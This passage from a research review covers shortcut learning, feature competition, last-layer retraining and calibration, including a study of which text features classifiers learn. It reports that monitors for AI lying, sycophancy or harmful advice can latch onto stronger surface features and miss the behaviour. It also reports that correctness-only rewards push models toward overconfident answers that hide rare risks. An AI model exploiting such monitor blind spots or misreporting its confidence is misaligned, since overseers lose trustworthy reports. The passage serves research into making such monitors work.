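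Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the early demonstrations used artificial data, such as stripes and stacked pictures, because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in natural data. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

### Predictivity and availability

A network's random starting weights already make some features easier to use than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed this with images of colored, textured shapes. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a larger network's activations (the numbers its units produce in response to an input). In untrained networks, probes identified color most accurately, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which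 two of these features predicted the label equally well. After training, probes identified color much more accurately than shape when those were the two features, and shape much more accurately than texture when those were. The less accurately identified feature was sometimes harder to identify than it had been before training.

Another experiment tested whether networks would choose an easy feature over a more reliable one. Half of each input's 32 bits carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried an XOR that matched the label 90% of the time. The networks used the XOR when the easy feature predicted the label poorly, but when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, they already relied on it more than on the XOR.

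That experiment had 256 training examples. A feature that is right 90% of the time saves 0.25 bits per example compared with one that is right 80% of the time, or about 65 bits in total. Under the compression account in the previous section, the network should choose the easy feature unless the XOR takes fewer than 65 extra bits to describe. The result may therefore depend on how small the dataset was.

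In 2024, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two things that earlier experiments had often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

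x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and the α's set how large each feature is in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. Both features are linear, so neither is simpler than the other in Shah and colleagues' sense. (In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which also increased the use of the shortcut.)

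Using the shortcut can improve accuracy. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the two features were correlated within each class. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight and is right 90.7% of the time. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network used the shortcut than the best classifier did. They tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and compared its answers with those from each feature alone. The resulting score, called shortcut bias, is zero for a network that weighs the features as the best classifier does and can rise to 1.

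When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favored the more available one. They also favored a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. One of the trained networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

Hermann and colleagues found a matching result in a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. They proved that a linear network is no more sensitive to one feature than to the other, whatever their availability, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. Here α is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance from the boundary to the average case of a class, measured in units of the feature's spread. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.84 for one that is right 80% of the time. Setting the two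 products equal gives the amplification at which a ReLU network is as sensitive to a shortcut as to a core feature that is right 90% of the time.

| How often the shortcut is right | Amplification needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 5.1 |
| 55% | 10 |

The theorem predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. The proof replaces the network with an approximation, and the two features differ only in the ninth derivative of the quantity that measures sensitivity. In their experiments on depth, Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut by a factor of 64, far beyond the point where the formula predicts a tie.

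Availability in this sense can depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose a record of a change gives the mass of material moved in tonnes. Converting it to kilograms multiplies the number by a thousand and doesn't change how it relates to importance, but a nonlinear network might then rely on it far more. Engineers usually rescale their inputs to prevent this, but they can't rescale features they haven't identified, such as how much of an image something takes up.

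Hermann and colleagues tested whether a feature's size affects how much a network relies on it. They drew a circle and a square in each image, used the color of each shape as a feature, and varied the shapes' sizes. A standard image network favored the larger shape even when its color predicted the label less reliably. They then trained networks on images from Waterbirds, varying how well the background predicted the label while the bird predicted it with 99% accuracy. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it contradicted the bird fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or taking away the background's color all raised accuracy on these images. So networks use the background in Waterbirds partly because it fills so much of the image.

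### Extractability and evidence in language models

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, then fine-tune them by training them further on examples of a particular task. The first stage may make it easy to extract some features that would otherwise be hard to extract.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) investigates why a language model may not use a feature it encodes. BERT, a language model from 2018, encodes who did what to whom well enough for a probe to recover it with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were real implications, and the other 10% were evidence against the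 shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. The first is each feature's extractability, which they measured by how quickly the model learns to detect the feature. They expressed this in bits, much as Marty and colleagues measured description length, with fewer bits meaning easier extraction. The second is the evidence against the shortcut, which they measured as the share of training examples that have the shortcut without the target.

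The first experiments used small networks trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which measured about 0.4 kilobits, while the target varied in difficulty. When the target was the presence of the number 1, at 0.3 kilobits, the network learned to ignore the shortcut even when only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, at 398 kilobits, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

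The language-model experiments used 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample to the shortcut, because the noun before the verb is still singular but the sentence is now ungrammatical.

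The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to classify almost perfectly. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned the target without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest testing this by training a model to extract a feature better and checking whether it uses that feature more.

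### Contests between 37 features of text

A 2026 project, carried out partly by an automated research system developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. The researchers chose 37 features of text, including being in Spanish, containing code, using metaphors, making false claims and giving harmful advice. For 663 pairs of these features, they could produce passages with both features, neither, only the first and only the second. For Spanish and code, these four kinds are Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code.

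The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that each had the intended features. The researchers trained a classifier on two of the four kinds, for example to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, and tested it on the other two. If it answered X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, it had learned to classify by language. They also reversed the pairing, training on English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

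Most of the classifiers came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Some were the model itself, fine-tuned to answer X or Y, and others were linear probes on its activations, averaged over the passage. The researchers scored each contest by how far the log-odds of the answers on the two conflicting kinds of passage favored one feature over the other.

A single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of these results. The difference between two features' strengths gives the predicted margin in a contest between them, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. Strengths calculated without a given pair correctly predicted that pair's winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first nearly always beat the third.

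For probes, there is a simple reason why this works. Let a be the average difference in activations between passages with and without feature A, and let b be the same for feature B. Suppose that the two features simply add up in the activations. A probe trained on passages with both features against passages with neither then points roughly in the direction a + b. Measured from the midpoint of the training classes, a passage with A but not B lies at (a − b)/2, so its score is

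(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the activations more, as measured by the feature's squared length. Yang and colleagues used the same measure of signal strength for networks early in training, and Hermann and colleagues varied something close to it when they amplified a feature.

A feature's strength in probes only partly predicted its strength in fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Fine-tuned models were much more sensitive to small planted marks, such as a random string of characters, than expected from the averaged activations. Activations at the point where the model is about to answer predicted strength in fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.85.

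The language of the passage and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim), harmful advice and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is worrying for anyone building a monitor for such behavior. If every example of sycophancy in the training data involves a user seeking validation, the monitor may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy toward everyone else.

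Making the losing feature more obvious had a limited effect. One test paired an emotional tone with lying and filled the false passages with extravagant lies, such as the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The fine-tuned model still sorted by tone, giving odds of about 270 to 1 that a flatly worded passage belonged with the unemotional ones, although every sentence in it was false. Across many pairs, intensifying the losing feature shifted fine-tuned models toward it by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse the result in 58% of close contests but not in decisive ones. With probes, it reversed only one of 663 contests.

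The ranking of features was similar in other models. Probe rankings had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four larger models, and fine-tuning rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. Models trained on preferences between answers, instead of on labels, also mostly relied on the same features.

A single score per feature doesn't fully explain which feature a network learns. In fine-tuning, reversing how two features were paired sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The researchers couldn't find out why. The scores also became less useful when six features competed at once.

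The lead author did not review the code in detail and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry was the process that generated the passages, which the lead author had only spot-checked. If the model that wrote the passages made lies less noticeable than emotional language, that would partly explain the low strength of lying. The test with extravagant lies reduces this worry but does not remove it.

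### Changing which feature wins

The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples in which the strong feature predicts the wrong label. The Redwood project found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues could not have distinguished the two effects, because they kept the dataset about the same size, so the number and the share rose together.

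The compression account predicts that the number of exceptions to a shortcut largely determines how complex a replacement can be before it takes more bits to describe than it saves. A predictor that uses only the shortcut leaves about 81 bits of uncertainty if there are 10 exceptions among 1,000 cases, and about 114 bits if there are 10 among 10,000. With 100 exceptions among 10,000 cases, again 1%, it leaves 808 bits. For someone collecting data about changes, this suggests that a fixed number of big but unimportant changes, and of small but important ones, might be enough to discourage judging importance by size, even in a very large dataset.

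The researchers also tried adding a whole third kind of passage to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature, and testing on the fourth kind. Nearly every classifier moved toward the weaker feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. The classifier labeled the fourth kind correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved behaviors such as lying. Adding the third kind made hardly any difference when the stronger feature was leetspeak.

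A classifier can fail on the fourth kind of example without having ignored the weaker feature. Suppose a monitor is meant to detect lying, and its training data contain emotional lies, unemotional truths and unemotional lies. The rule "the passage is a lie" fits all three kinds, but so does "the passage is a lie or is emotional". The second rule uses lying to tell the unemotional passages apart, but it gets every emotional truth wrong. Only data of the fourth kind, emotional truths, can distinguish between the two rules.

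Telling the model what to look for took less effort and often worked. The researchers put an instruction before each passage that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else. In fine-tuning, this usually moved the model toward that feature, including in most of the cases where it had favored a different one. The instruction made almost no difference to probes on the passage, because it changed the model's answers but barely changed how the model represented the text.

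A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did somewhat better, though it is also from a newer generation, so its size may not be the only reason. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features became stronger, especially harmful advice, but the others generally remained weak. Naming the feature also worked well with this model, even for lying. Both results are mildly encouraging for Christiano's proposal, in which the learner predicts the answer to a question that people can put into words. A large language model's training data probably includes a lot of text about what people object to, and asking it whether people would object to a change specifies which of its many features to use.

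### When neither feature wins

When two features had almost the same strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs ended in what the researchers call a collapse, in which the model confidently gave one fixed answer to nearly every input, did no better than chance, and appeared to use neither feature. In other cases, training again on the same data changed which feature the model learned.

This result may not be a counterexample to Christiano's argument, although it looks like one because two easy and perfectly predictive features were available and the model seemed to fall back on neither. The researchers scored their contests on the two kinds of passage left out of training, and they don't specify whether the collapsed models also failed on new passages of the kinds they had trained on. A model could learn its training task perfectly and still give the same answer on every conflicting passage,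 if it had learned to answer X only when both features are present.

| Passage | Uses only A | Uses only B | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (in training) | X | X | X |
| Neither (in training) | Y | Y | Y |
| A only (test) | X | Y | Y |
| B only (test) | Y | X | Y |

The model in the last column always answers Y on the test passages and is right half the time, whichever feature is treated as correct. It still uses both features and does as well as possible on data like the training data, which is all that follows from the argument.

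The collapse may have been more general, given the words "nearly every input". If the models also gave the same answer to both kinds of training passage, they had failed to learn a task that either feature would have solved. A model that confidently gives the same answer every time, when half the labels are different, has a far higher log loss than one that always predicts 50%. That optimization error would be large enough to make the bound useless, and it would be an exception to the claim that trained networks do at least as well as a base-rate guess. An engineer could easily notice the failure by checking a few held-out examples of the training kind, and could then retrain the model from a different random start, which on these figures would succeed more often than not.

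### What if the network cannot learn the target?

In nearly all of these experiments, the network could have learned the feature it didn't rely on. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the stripes perfectly when nothing simpler was available, and BERT and T5 learned all 20 grammatical targets in isolation. The experiments therefore show which feature a network uses when it could use either. Christiano's learner, by contrast, uses the size of a change because it has nothing better to use.

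Lovering and colleagues' experiments with number sequences come closest to isolating the effect of difficulty, because they made the target harder while keeping the shortcut and the amount of evidence the same. The networks relied more on the shortcut as the target became harder, but all of them eventually learned to recognize the target, at least in sequences that also contained the shortcut. One of their language models, however, learned only 11 of the 20 targets in isolation. It used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The relation between extractability and the evidence needed was less clear for this model, and Lovering and colleagues did not separately analyze the nine targets it failed to learn.

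A direct test would keep the correlated feature and its reliability fixed while making the target harder, until a network of a given size could no longer learn the target in isolation. It would then compare the network's probabilities with the base-rate guess. The test should also use a weakly correlated feature, because the shortcuts in these experiments were usually right at least 80% of the time, whereas only 1% of big changes are important.

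The contests are more directly relevant to which correlate a learner uses when it can't learn the target. Suppose a learner reads descriptions of changes, and the length of a description predicts importance exactly as well as the size of the change does. Length could well be the more available feature, because it affects the whole text, while size might appear in a single number. A learner that used length would meet the bound as easily as one that used size, but it would also let through a huge change described in one line.

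## Is the harder concept learned anyway, and can it be recovered?

A network that judges by the background may still hold enough information to recognize the bird. Most classifiers end with a linear layer, which turns the activations h(x) of the layer before it into a score:

f(x) = w · h(x) + c.

A network represents a feature if a simple function of h(x) can recover it. It uses the feature if its answers change when the feature changes. A network can represent the core feature but hardly use it if the weights w are small on the activations that carry it and large on those that carry the shortcut.

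To test for this, engineers keep h fixed, discard w and c, and fit new ones on balanced data, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The new layer can only reweight what h(x) already contains. If it does much better than the old one, the core feature was already in h(x) and the old layer gave it too little weight.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test on several datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group that the classifier gets wrong most often. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background.

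A standard image network learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection, before further training on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain gray. A network whose training images contained no exceptions to the shortcut scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on gray. Busy backgrounds may cause some errors even without a shortcut, since a network trained only on gray backgrounds fell from 95.5% to 75.2% on ordinary images. The score for a whole image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a new last layer could reduce the background's influence while still using the information about the bird.

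To retrain the layer, they took every image of the smallest group in a held-out set and an equal number from each other group, about 500 images for Waterbirds. They fitted the new layer with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, repeated this on ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Before | After |
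|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are related | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points because the classifiers gave up shortcuts that were useful on data like the training data.

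Kirichenko and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each, assigned each class a color, and varied how often a digit's color matched its class.

| Color matches class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on data with no link between color and class reached 94.5%. In the last two rows, the original network misclassified every image in its worst group, yet its activations contained enough information about the digits to classify most of those images correctly.

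The improvement comes from the balanced data rather than from retraining itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Their measurements did not support the explanation they had expected, that training squeezes all examples of a class together and retraining on new examples undoes the damage.

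### How much does successful retraining prove?

On Waterbirds, the new layer probably uses the core feature already present in the activations rather than learning it from the balanced data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on the same balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so 500 images are far too few to learn to recognize the birds.

It is less clear that the network learned about birds while training on Waterbirds. A new last layer on the original ImageNet network, which had never trained on Waterbirds, reached 88.7%. A network that started from random weights and trained only on Waterbirds reached 6.9% before retraining and 53.9% after. Most of the recovered ability therefore came from ImageNet. CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn the core feature alongside a shortcut, because the dataset is much larger and, for a network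 that started from random weights, retraining raised accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

Probes can also detect features in an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen used images of a large letter made up of copies of a smaller one. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a feature, unless the result is compared with one from an untrained network or a network trained on a task where the feature doesn't help.

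Kirichenko and colleagues made such a comparison with stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the lower half showed the harder core feature. They trained one network on whole images in which the two halves always agreed and another on the digits alone, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced whole images. The table combines these results with figures from the first version of their paper, and all the values are for the worst group.

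| Core feature | Trained on both halves, then retrained | Trained on the digit only, then retrained | Trained on the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 7 or 9 | 99% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 90% | 92.1% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 62% | 61.4% | 90% |

Before retraining, the networks trained on both halves scored 0% in all three cases. Only the first row shows that the network learned something about the core feature. In the second, the core feature was recoverable, but it would have been just as recoverable from a network trained only on digits. In the third, the network could have learned to tell cars from trucks, but with a perfect and much simpler shortcut available, it did little better than guessing, even after retraining. The 77.3% for perfectly predictive colors may also be partly due to general-purpose features that happen to distinguish digits.

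When the shortcut failed in 1% or 5% of training images, the retrained networks did better than the digit-only comparison in all three cases. These few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn features they might not have learned otherwise.

### Why some features are missing

Training can also make a feature harder to recover. Hermann and Lampinen found this for shape when color always agreed with it, though shape was still partly recoverable. Features unrelated to the label also became harder to recover, but accuracy stayed above chance.

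The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar gives one reason why exceptions matter so much. If they are rare enough, the weights for the XOR stay close to their tiny starting values throughout the training period that the theorem covers, so a new last layer has very little to amplify. In simulations with more exceptions, the network split into two groups of units, one with large weights for the XOR and small weights for the shortcut, and the other with the reverse. The XOR group was larger when exceptions were more common. This split is ideal for retraining, because a new last layer can give more weight to the XOR group.

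Noise matters as well. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, studied a linear network that predicts a number y from a core signal s and a shortcut z. In training,

y = s + e_core and z = y + e_short,

where the two noise terms have variances C and S. In use, z no longer contains y and is only the noise e_short. The best prediction in training is αs + (1 − α)z, with

α = S/(C + S),

so the cleaner feature gets more weight.

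Suppose the network stores this mixture in a single unit. If C = 1 and S = 4, α is 0.8. In use, the unit contains 0.8s + 0.2e_short, and a new last layer can multiply it by 1.25 to recover s with added noise of variance 0.25. If C = 4 and S = 1, α is 0.2, and recovering s means multiplying by 5, which adds noise of variance 16. A smaller multiplier would give a lower error, although it would recover only part of s.

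Ye and colleagues proved that when the noise in the core feature (C) is smaller than the noise in the spurious feature (S), long training followed by retraining brings the error to at most 1 + C/S times the lowest possible. When C is larger, they proved a lower bound on the error that can be far above the lowest possible. Waterbirds is a favorable case because the bird always matches the label, while the background fails to match it 5% of the time. When Ye and colleagues added noise to stacked pictures so that the core feature was noisier, ordinary training left a pretrained network with worse features than it started with. They propose learning some features without the labels, freezing them, and training only the rest on the labels.

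Importance could be hard to recover. If reviewers often disagree about what matters but almost always flag a change marked "urgent", the mark predicts their flags more reliably than importance does, and the network may keep too little information about importance to recover. On real data, recovery can be partial. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy on medical images, but that the classifier remained susceptible to the shortcut.

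### Moving a classifier to the core feature

Balancing removes the shortcut's advantage by giving every group, meaning each combination of label and shortcut, the same total weight. Engineers can either weight each example in inverse proportion to its group's size or discard examples until the groups are equal. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so discarding leaves only 224 of 4,795. A pretrained network trained on such a subset still reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, according to Kirichenko and colleagues. Balancing requires knowing what the shortcut is and its value for every training example, while retraining the last layer requires this only for a small held-out set.

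Some methods infer the groups instead. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer with each held-out example weighted in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the first network's probability for the correct label. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have a low p, so this amounts to balancing, as Hill and colleagues point out. The method depends on the first network's mistakes being a good guide to which examples contradict the shortcut, and Qiu and colleagues found that sometimes they are not. Many of these methods also need group labels on a validation set to choose their settings.

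Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the predictor f that minimizes

max over groups g of L_g(f),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, it increases the weight of whichever groups currently have the highest loss, so a group of difficult images can end up counting for more than an equal share. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, close to the results of retraining the last layer. It needs to know the group of every training example.

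Both methods rely on the learner having something better to use than the shortcut. If a learner can tell only big changes from small ones, balancing the four combinations of size and importance makes size useless, and the learner's best prediction is 50% for every change. Group DRO gives the same result. If the learner gives every big change a probability q of being important, its losses on the important and unimportant ones are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), and the larger of the two is lowest at q = 50%. On the real mix of changes, this prediction has a log loss of 0.69, about a hundred times that of the base-rate guess. So although these methods can help a learner that neglects the core feature, they stop a learner that cannot learn it from falling back on the shortcut.

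A third approach trains several models that all fit the labeled data but must disagree on other inputs. With K models, the objective has the form

average loss of the K models − β × average disagreement between them,

where β sets how strongly the models are pushed apart. If one model uses the background, another can disagree with it on a duck in a forest only by using something else. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But there must be unlabeled cases where the shortcut and the core feature conflict, and someone must then choose between the models. Kirichenko and colleagues note that one such method, by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, relies on having enough of these cases in the validation set to make the choice.

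Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, show that a single model's accuracy can depend on luck. Their networks adapt to blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs without labels, by adjusting themselves until their predictions become more confident. Five runs that differed only in their random seed became almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several versions of a network at once, push them to differ, and average their predictions, which improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points. Averaging removes the need to choose a version, but it doesn't ensure that any of them uses the core feature.

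### When a strong shortcut helped

Balancing the data from the start can also prevent a network from learning the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even in one task, and whether the first number was in another. They trained each kind of network from 30 random starts on 16,384 lists, and counted a run as successful if it ever correctly classified all 2,048 test lists, on which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

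The table gives the share of successful runs when the shortcut was the largest number. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which numbers in the list to read.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

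With the first number as the shortcut, the largest network's success rate rose from 0% to 67% and then 77%. In two further tasks, the answer was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, so an uninformative shortcut was right a third of the time. With the first number's remainder as the shortcut, the largest network succeeded in no runs when the shortcut was right a third of the time, in 90% when it was right half the time, and in 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. A shortcut that carried information about the answer helped, even when it was usually wrong.

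Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the network quickly learns the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it contribute almost no gradient. Most of the gradient then comes from the exceptions, and a network with enough capacity reorganizes to fit them. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the other examples in the two-layer, two-head network, and about 9 times as large in the one-layer, one-head network, which kept using the shortcut.

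The base-rate guess implies a ratio of 9, with a pull of 0.9 on each exception and 0.1 on each example that fits. By the earlier calculation for gradient starvation, the core feature should then get only 36% of its normal pull, so saturation doesn't fully explain why imbalance helps.

The shortcut may also be a step toward the answer, like the first term of a staircase function, because working out whether a sum is odd or even involves working out whether each number is. Chou and Hoang found that when reliance on the largest number peaked, attention heads already encoded odd and even fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.86 when the networks first succeeded. If this is why the shortcut helps, a strong but unrelated shortcut, such as the color of the digits, would not help in the same way. They did not test this, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

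The effect has limits. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at some point, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the largest network succeeded in every run without any imbalance. In the remainder task with the largest number as the shortcut, the best result was 50%, from a one-layer network. Chou and Hoang did not test any debiasing methods, but their results fit the order used by Kirichenko and colleagues, who first trained the network on imbalanced data and then trained only the last layer on balanced data.

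### Unable to learn or not using

Unlike Christiano's learner, most of the classifiers in these experiments could have learned the feature they neglected. Researchers can distinguish three conditions by training the same network on the core feature alone and, separately, retraining the last layer of the original network.

| Condition | Core feature trained alone | Last layer retrained | Example |
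|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn it | Fails | Fails | The GloVe model on nine of 20 grammatical targets |
| Could learn it, but the shortcut crowds it out | Succeeds | Fails | Cars and trucks under a perfectly predictive digit |
| Represents it but underuses it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Waterbirds with a pretrained network |

(The GloVe entry under retraining is an expectation, since Lovering and colleagues did not run that test.)

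Only the first condition matches the argument's assumption. Waterbirds and the colored digits, often cited as examples of networks falling back on simple features, provide little evidence about whether a network makes a good base-rate guess when the target is too hard to learn. They do show that a network's reliance on a simple feature is not evidence that the target is too hard for it.

The running example probably belongs in the first row. Learning the size of changes barely reduces the training signal for other features, so if a network represented importance well, training would strongly favor using it. If a well-trained network still relies only on size, retraining its last layer is unlikely to help. The network needs more examples, more computation or better inputs, and until it has them, the base-rate guess may be the best it can do.

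## Are the learned probabilities good enough to act on?

Christiano's fourth premise requires probabilities that a system can act on, but learning theory guarantees them only under conditions that are hard to check in advance. Researchers have measured how close trained networks come to producing such probabilities, mostly on data similar to their training data.

### Calibration on familiar data

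The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted answer, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. A network that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 10%.

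In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was no longer true. The networks it tested typically had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10%, and a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories reached 16.5%. Nearly all the error was overconfidence. Once a network has fitted its training labels, it can lower its log loss on them further only by becoming more confident, as in logistic regression. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

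Temperature scaling reduces calibration error by dividing all of a network's scores by one number, T, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out examples. It cut the 16.5% error to 1.3%, and brought two ImageNet networks from about 6% to about 2%.

Later networks needed less correction. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. Two vision transformers, for example, had expected calibration errors of 1.0% and 1.7% on ImageNet. Large, accurate networks therefore need not be overconfident, and for ordinary image classification their probabilities seem good enough to act on.

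### Language models after further training

A system that predicts human objections is more likely to be built on a language model, and a language model's calibration depends heavily on the last stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several studies, including the one by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in which calibration got much worse after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

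"Further training" covers two different procedures. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right label and minimizes log loss. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a task close to Christiano's, judging whether a prompt is safe. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 500 examples and measured the ECE on the rest of the dataset.

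| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 3.9% | 10.7% |

Reinforcement learning gave 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher accuracy but left the models almost certain of nearly every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues traced this to the reasoning the models write before answering. In at least 94% of sampled answers from the original models, the final word had a probability above 99%, so there were hardly any cautious answers to reward. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite label. The model switched its answer more than 92% of the time and was just as certain as before. Its final probability therefore reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer rather than how likely the answer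 was to be right.

Rewarding a model only for correctness also makes its probabilities less reliable. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a model maximizes such a reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, it solved more problems but became more overconfident, with its average confidence rising from about 88% to above 98%. The incentive is worse for rare events. If only 1% of big changes are important, a model that always answers "not important" gets 99% of the available reward, and it gains nothing by reporting the 1% chance that a change is important.

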